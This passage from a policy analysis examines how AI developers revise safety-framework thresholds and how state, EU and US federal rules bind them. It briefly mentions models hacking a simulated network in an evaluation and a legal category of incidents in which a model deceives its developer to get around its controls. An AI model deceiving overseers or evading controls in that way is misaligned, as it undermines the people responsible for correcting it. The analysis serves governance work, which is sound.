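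This reading makes some sense. A model that can find flaws in software but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage than one that can work for a week. OpenAI quite possibly had this in mind when it wrote the framework. But the text did not clearly state the condition, and OpenAI relied on indirect tests to decide whether the model met it. The new reading therefore replaced a requirement that followed automatically from the High rating with another judgement by the company.

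Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. The same principle would suit safety frameworks. If OpenAI had noticed the ambiguity before the release, it could have applied the stricter reading to this model and amended the text for the next one. Resolving the ambiguity in its own favour when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient comes close to eroding the framework. A single case cannot show a trend, though, and OpenAI's next major determination went the other way.

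### Astra

OpenAI's next major determination was on Astra, as described in the previous section. Over August and September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking and paused the company's largest planned training run. It made both decisions itself, against its short-term commercial interest.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later published evidence that it thought supported OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), released on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. The test was easier for the models in some ways because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. However, the institute had not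 deliberately planted a way in.

The UK result is a stronger check than most in this area because the institute tested the models itself rather than relying on OpenAI's data. The opposite happened with MORSECORP, where an outsider using the same list of requirements found a score 246 points lower than the company's own.

A sceptic could still discount the case somewhat, because many people were already watching the company after the Hugging Face break-in that summer, and a low rating would have been difficult to defend. Calling a model critically dangerous also tells customers that it is extremely good. The rating did not keep the models off the market for long, as GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by December.

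None of this explains the pause very well. If OpenAI had wanted only the publicity, it could have announced the rating and carried on training. More plausibly, the incident frightened people at the company, as similar events have frightened regulators, and they read the framework more strictly as a result. That would make Astra a real exception to erosion, but perhaps not one to expect in a year without such an incident.

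### Telling a justified revision from erosion

Developers should change their frameworks when they learn something new, but a developer that finds its framework inconvenient can usually claim to have done so. The reasons a developer gives are therefore weak evidence that a change was justified. Four other kinds of evidence would be more useful.

A change is less suspicious if the company makes it long before any model is near the threshold. Anthropic's removal of insiders in May 2025 and its redefinition of the research threshold in July 2026 both look worse when judged by their timing than on their merits. A rule against applying changes to models already in training would remove most of the doubt, though the company would need an exception for changes that make the text stricter.

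Anthropic could publish each determination under both the current definition and the previous one. If a model crosses neither threshold, the revision has made no difference so far. If it crosses only the old one, readers know exactly what no longer counts because of the revision, and can decide whether they accept the reason for the change. For the research threshold, Anthropic would report whether a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, which it must already have a fairly good idea of. This would take little work and reveal no trade secrets.

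A developer that is honestly correcting mistakes should sometimes find that an old threshold was too lenient. Anthropic has added thresholds as well as removed them. Since 2025, though, the parts of its policy that it has loosened have mostly concerned what it must do, while the parts it has tightened have mostly concerned what it must document or show to others. GovAI thinks this could be a good trade. That depends on whether someone uses the reports to demand safeguards that Anthropic no longer promises.

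If a company's determinations never delay a release, its thresholds are probably having little effect, however carefully it applies them. OpenAI's paused training run and Anthropic's six-week delay both count in the companies' favour. The GPT-5.3-Codex release counts against OpenAI because the company chose the less demanding reading.

The difficulty with all four is the small number of cases. The German banking study had 45 banks, thousands of loans and five years of defaults, whereas only a few developers have made difficult determinations, each about a different model and often under new wording. The most informative case would be a developer declaring a threshold crossed when doing so was expensive, there had been no recent incident, nobody was watching closely, and it could have got away with saying otherwise. Anthropic's declaration in November met part of that description, but it was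 not expensive.

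## What AI laws add to frameworks that developers write themselves

A developer that broke its own framework used to face little more than criticism. Since January 2026 it has also risked a fine in California, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three laws require the developer itself to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, publish that level, and then follow what it published.

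American meat plants also write limits that then bind them, but an inspector can find a plant's plan inadequate. None of the three state laws expressly gives an official that power over a developer's thresholds.

### Bound to its own words

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. This means a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both criteria are fixed numerical thresholds, though outsiders can check revenue more easily than the amount of computing used. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales is exempt from the requirement, however capable its model is.

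The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft, and risks from models used only internally. With each major release, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue over violations.

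New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
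| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's law was tougher at first. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that outside audits, which were in earlier drafts, were also dropped, as was a ban on releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have given the state its own standard to enforce, though a vague one. However, matching California spares developers from following two sets of rules.

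The incident deadlines are less strict than they look, because the developer is the first to judge whether it has had a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face had no reported injuries, so it would probably have counted only if it fit the fourth kind, and a company could dispute whether it showed "materially increased" risk.

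These laws make it illegal for a company to drop a published promise without explaining the change. A year earlier, the Midas Project could not have based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on SB 53. However, that dispute was over ambiguous wording, and the laws give developers a reason to write ambiguously. If a framework promises monitoring that can pause training within 30 minutes, a prosecutor can prove that the company took 40, so it is much safer for the company to promise only "appropriate monitoring."

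A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its other ones. OpenAI already has one document for meeting legal requirements and another for its capability thresholds. How much of the thresholds document is legally enforceable may depend on how the legal requirements document refers to it.

### The harm is fixed, the threshold is not

The three laws set how much harm counts as catastrophic. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

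An incident that killed 300 people would legally count as catastrophic but would not meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people.

The laws also exclude information the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's model would have given the same answer, an excuse that Meta's "uniquely enable" test seemed to allow.

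But the laws still let the developer decide how well a model must do, and on which test, before a risk of 50 deaths is foreseeable and material. They require a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, and a developer could probably satisfy that with a threshold no model will reach for years. The laws also allow a competitor clause, since a developer that relaxes its safeguards under one is following its framework.

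California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify them. Those definitions determine who the law applies to, so the yearly review doesn't include the capability thresholds.

### A threshold raised in March

Suppose a developer's framework calls for tighter security if a model raises novices' success rate at a weapons planning exercise by at least 10 percentage points. The developer's new model raises the rate by 12 points, and the security work would take two months. The developer changes the threshold to 15 points on 1 March and releases the model on 8 March.

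In California this is probably legal, because the developer is complying with the framework it has on the day of release. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which means by 31 March. Customers could therefore use the model for 23 days before the public sees the new threshold. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not assign any official to approve it. If the developer had released the model without first changing the threshold, it would have broken the law.

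Some parts of the law would make this awkward. The developer must summarise its risk assessment by 8 March, and a summary implying that the model had passed the old threshold would be misleading. Employees who work on these risks can go to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. A framework can also restrict how it is amended. Anthropic's policy requires a new version to be published by the day it takes effect, so a company legally bound to that text couldn't use the 30 days unless it amended that requirement first.

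The fine would do little to deter even a developer that skipped the amendment. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest the law covers, and a new model that should raise that by a fifth. A two-month delay would cost it about $17 million in sales, while the fine is at most $1 million per violation. In the penalty account, the company gains by avoiding the delay even if $p$ is 1, unless a court finds many violations or the profit on those sales is very small. The company may worry more about how customers and investors would react to a lawsuit.

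The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule, but it creates a new office inside the state's financial regulator to administer the law. Developers pay for the office, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use these powers to learn of changes sooner, though a rule that shortened a deadline set by the legislature would invite a legal challenge. New York also makes each large developer file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and is not a licence.

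### What an Illinois auditor could catch

Illinois goes a significant step further by requiring an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework and disclosure duties, including the duty to follow its own framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly demanding conditions for audits. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site or take no notes. The auditor's report must explain any material failure to comply and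 assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit should catch a developer that has a sound rule and doesn't follow it. For example, a competent auditor who compared Anthropic's written safeguard with the systems in use would have had a decent chance of finding that filters were missing on contractors' chats.

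An auditor reviewing the March release could establish that the developer raised the threshold a week before it would have applied, but would probably still have to report that the developer had complied. A determined auditor would have some room to criticise the timing when assessing internal controls. But the report might appear many months after the release, and a bad report doesn't stop a developer from selling a model.

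The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did before the Gujarat experiment. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's findings, but an auditor can still worry about being rehired. Nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work, and the law entitles state officials only to a redacted report.

### "Acceptable" risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power over the developer's judgement. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The model is covered unless its developer persuades the European Commission that it doesn't pose that risk.

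The developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to show that it has done so. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could drop persuasion from its own framework, but as a signatory it still has to assess harmful manipulation for the Commission.

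For each danger, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It would normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. It promises to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Much as in California, the company is therefore the first to judge whether the risks meet the criteria it set.

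The Code eases some duties for a model that the company judges "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Most importantly, such a model doesn't need independent outside evaluators. This is sensible because a slightly smaller version of a well-tested model shouldn't need the whole process again. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The weakness is that the company makes this comparison itself, and if it decides that the model qualifies, it doesn't need the outside evaluators who might have disagreed.

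A company at least can't compare each new model with the last exempt one, because the earlier model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This makes it harder for small changes to add up across a series of exempt models. American nuclear operators face no such limit.

In the March example, a signatory would have to send the changed framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days and explain the change. It would normally also have to send the office a report on the model by the release date. The Commission can demand more information, test the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Penalties under the Act began to apply in August 2026, according to a timeline from FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. Penalties for these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,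 so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a penalty of up to €600 million.

The developer could still release its model on 8 March, since it doesn't need prior approval. But it would have to defend the new threshold to the AI Office, which could reject it. How well this check works will depend a lot on whether the Office has enough qualified staff.

### Declaring oneself outside the high-risk list

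The AI Act has a clause for ordinary products that relies more fully on self-assessment. An annex lists uses that are normally high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a company may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is on the list, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision.

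Software that converts job applications to a standard layout would probably not count as high-risk. A listed system that profiles people always does, which includes software that profiles and ranks applicants. A program that marks some applications as "incomplete" is harder to classify, especially if recruiters never open those applications.

The original Act required the company to document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database, which made such judgements about scope easier to check. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement and keep only the documentation, which companies would show to authorities on request, so an authority would have had to suspect a system before it could ask about it.

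The final amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not go that far. The Council of the EU adopted it in June 2026 with changes to the registration duty (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). FEDIL describes the result as "reduced registration requirements" for companies that judge a listed system not to be high-risk. Even short entries give authorities a count of these judgements and a list to sample from. The FDA has never had either for food ingredients.

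The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a company that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The duties for listed systems now start in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies use the clause.

### An accord with dates but no penalties

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

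Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. They apply during training as well as after release.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The company decides what its controls are meant to do, so the auditor could approve a weak control that worked as the company intended.

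The original accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

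The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme but improves on it by using outside auditors. It also brings auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company that had made its promise to the president in public, and that may deter it more than a $1 million fine would. But the embarrassment is a deterrent only while the administration keeps paying attention.

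### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and probably move towards specific rules over time, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities using a set protocol. Their reasons for starting with principles are much like those for other self-assessment clauses. One is that developers currently know more than regulators.

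Schuett and colleagues made the flexible first stage conditional on regulators closely overseeing how developers applied the principles, and on governments urgently building the expertise to do so. The American states have adopted the flexibility with much less oversight. California's emergency services office receives the reports, but nobody there has to decide whether a threshold is reasonable.

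In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose getting some oversight sooner by having an independent reviewer check whether a company is following its framework. They expect this to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warn of leaks, cost and damage to reputations. They set out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in what the reviewer sees, what the public learns and what happens after a bad finding. By these standards, Illinois gives the reviewer extensive access but attaches modest consequences to a bad finding.

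A common objection is that there are too few qualified reviewers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise it needs, and the accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors well before then. A shortage of reviewers helped stall the Pentagon's outside assessments. The EU Code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This exemption makes sense, but it gives companies little reason to help train evaluators.

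The objection is weaker here than it was for the Pentagon. There are thousands of defence contractors but only a handful of companies that build frontier models, so a few good teams could review them all. But a reviewer with only six possible clients would risk losing much of its business by offending a few of them. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Illinois bars financial ties between the developer and the audit firm, but for individual auditors it requires only that the report list any conflicts of interest.

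Adding reviewers would not settle who chooses the threshold. A compliance review takes the framework as written, so even the best reviewer would have to accept a threshold that was precise but far too high.

The table sets these regimes against the six closing devices, and adds whether an official can reject the company's judgement:

| | California and New York | Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | EU, Article 6(3) | White House accord |
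|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line criterion | For who is covered, not for capability | For who is covered, not for capability | For which models are covered, not for acceptable risk | Profiling always counts as high-risk | None |
| Floor under the company's own estimate | None | None | None, though signatories must assess four dangers | None | None; companies set their own minimum standards |
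| Coverage by default, exemption on application | No | No | Yes; the Commission decides | Covered by default, but the company exempts itself | No |
| Compulsory notice | Summary at release; changed framework within 30 days | Summary at release; changed framework within 30 days from 2028 | Signatories send frameworks and model reports to the AI Office | Reduced registration | None |
| Third-party assessor | Not required | Yearly from 2028, for compliance only | For signatories, with exceptions | Not required | Promised by 31 December 2026 |
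| Penalty for false declarations | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules | None |
| Official who can reject the judgement | No express power over thresholds | No express power over thresholds | The Commission | National authorities | None |
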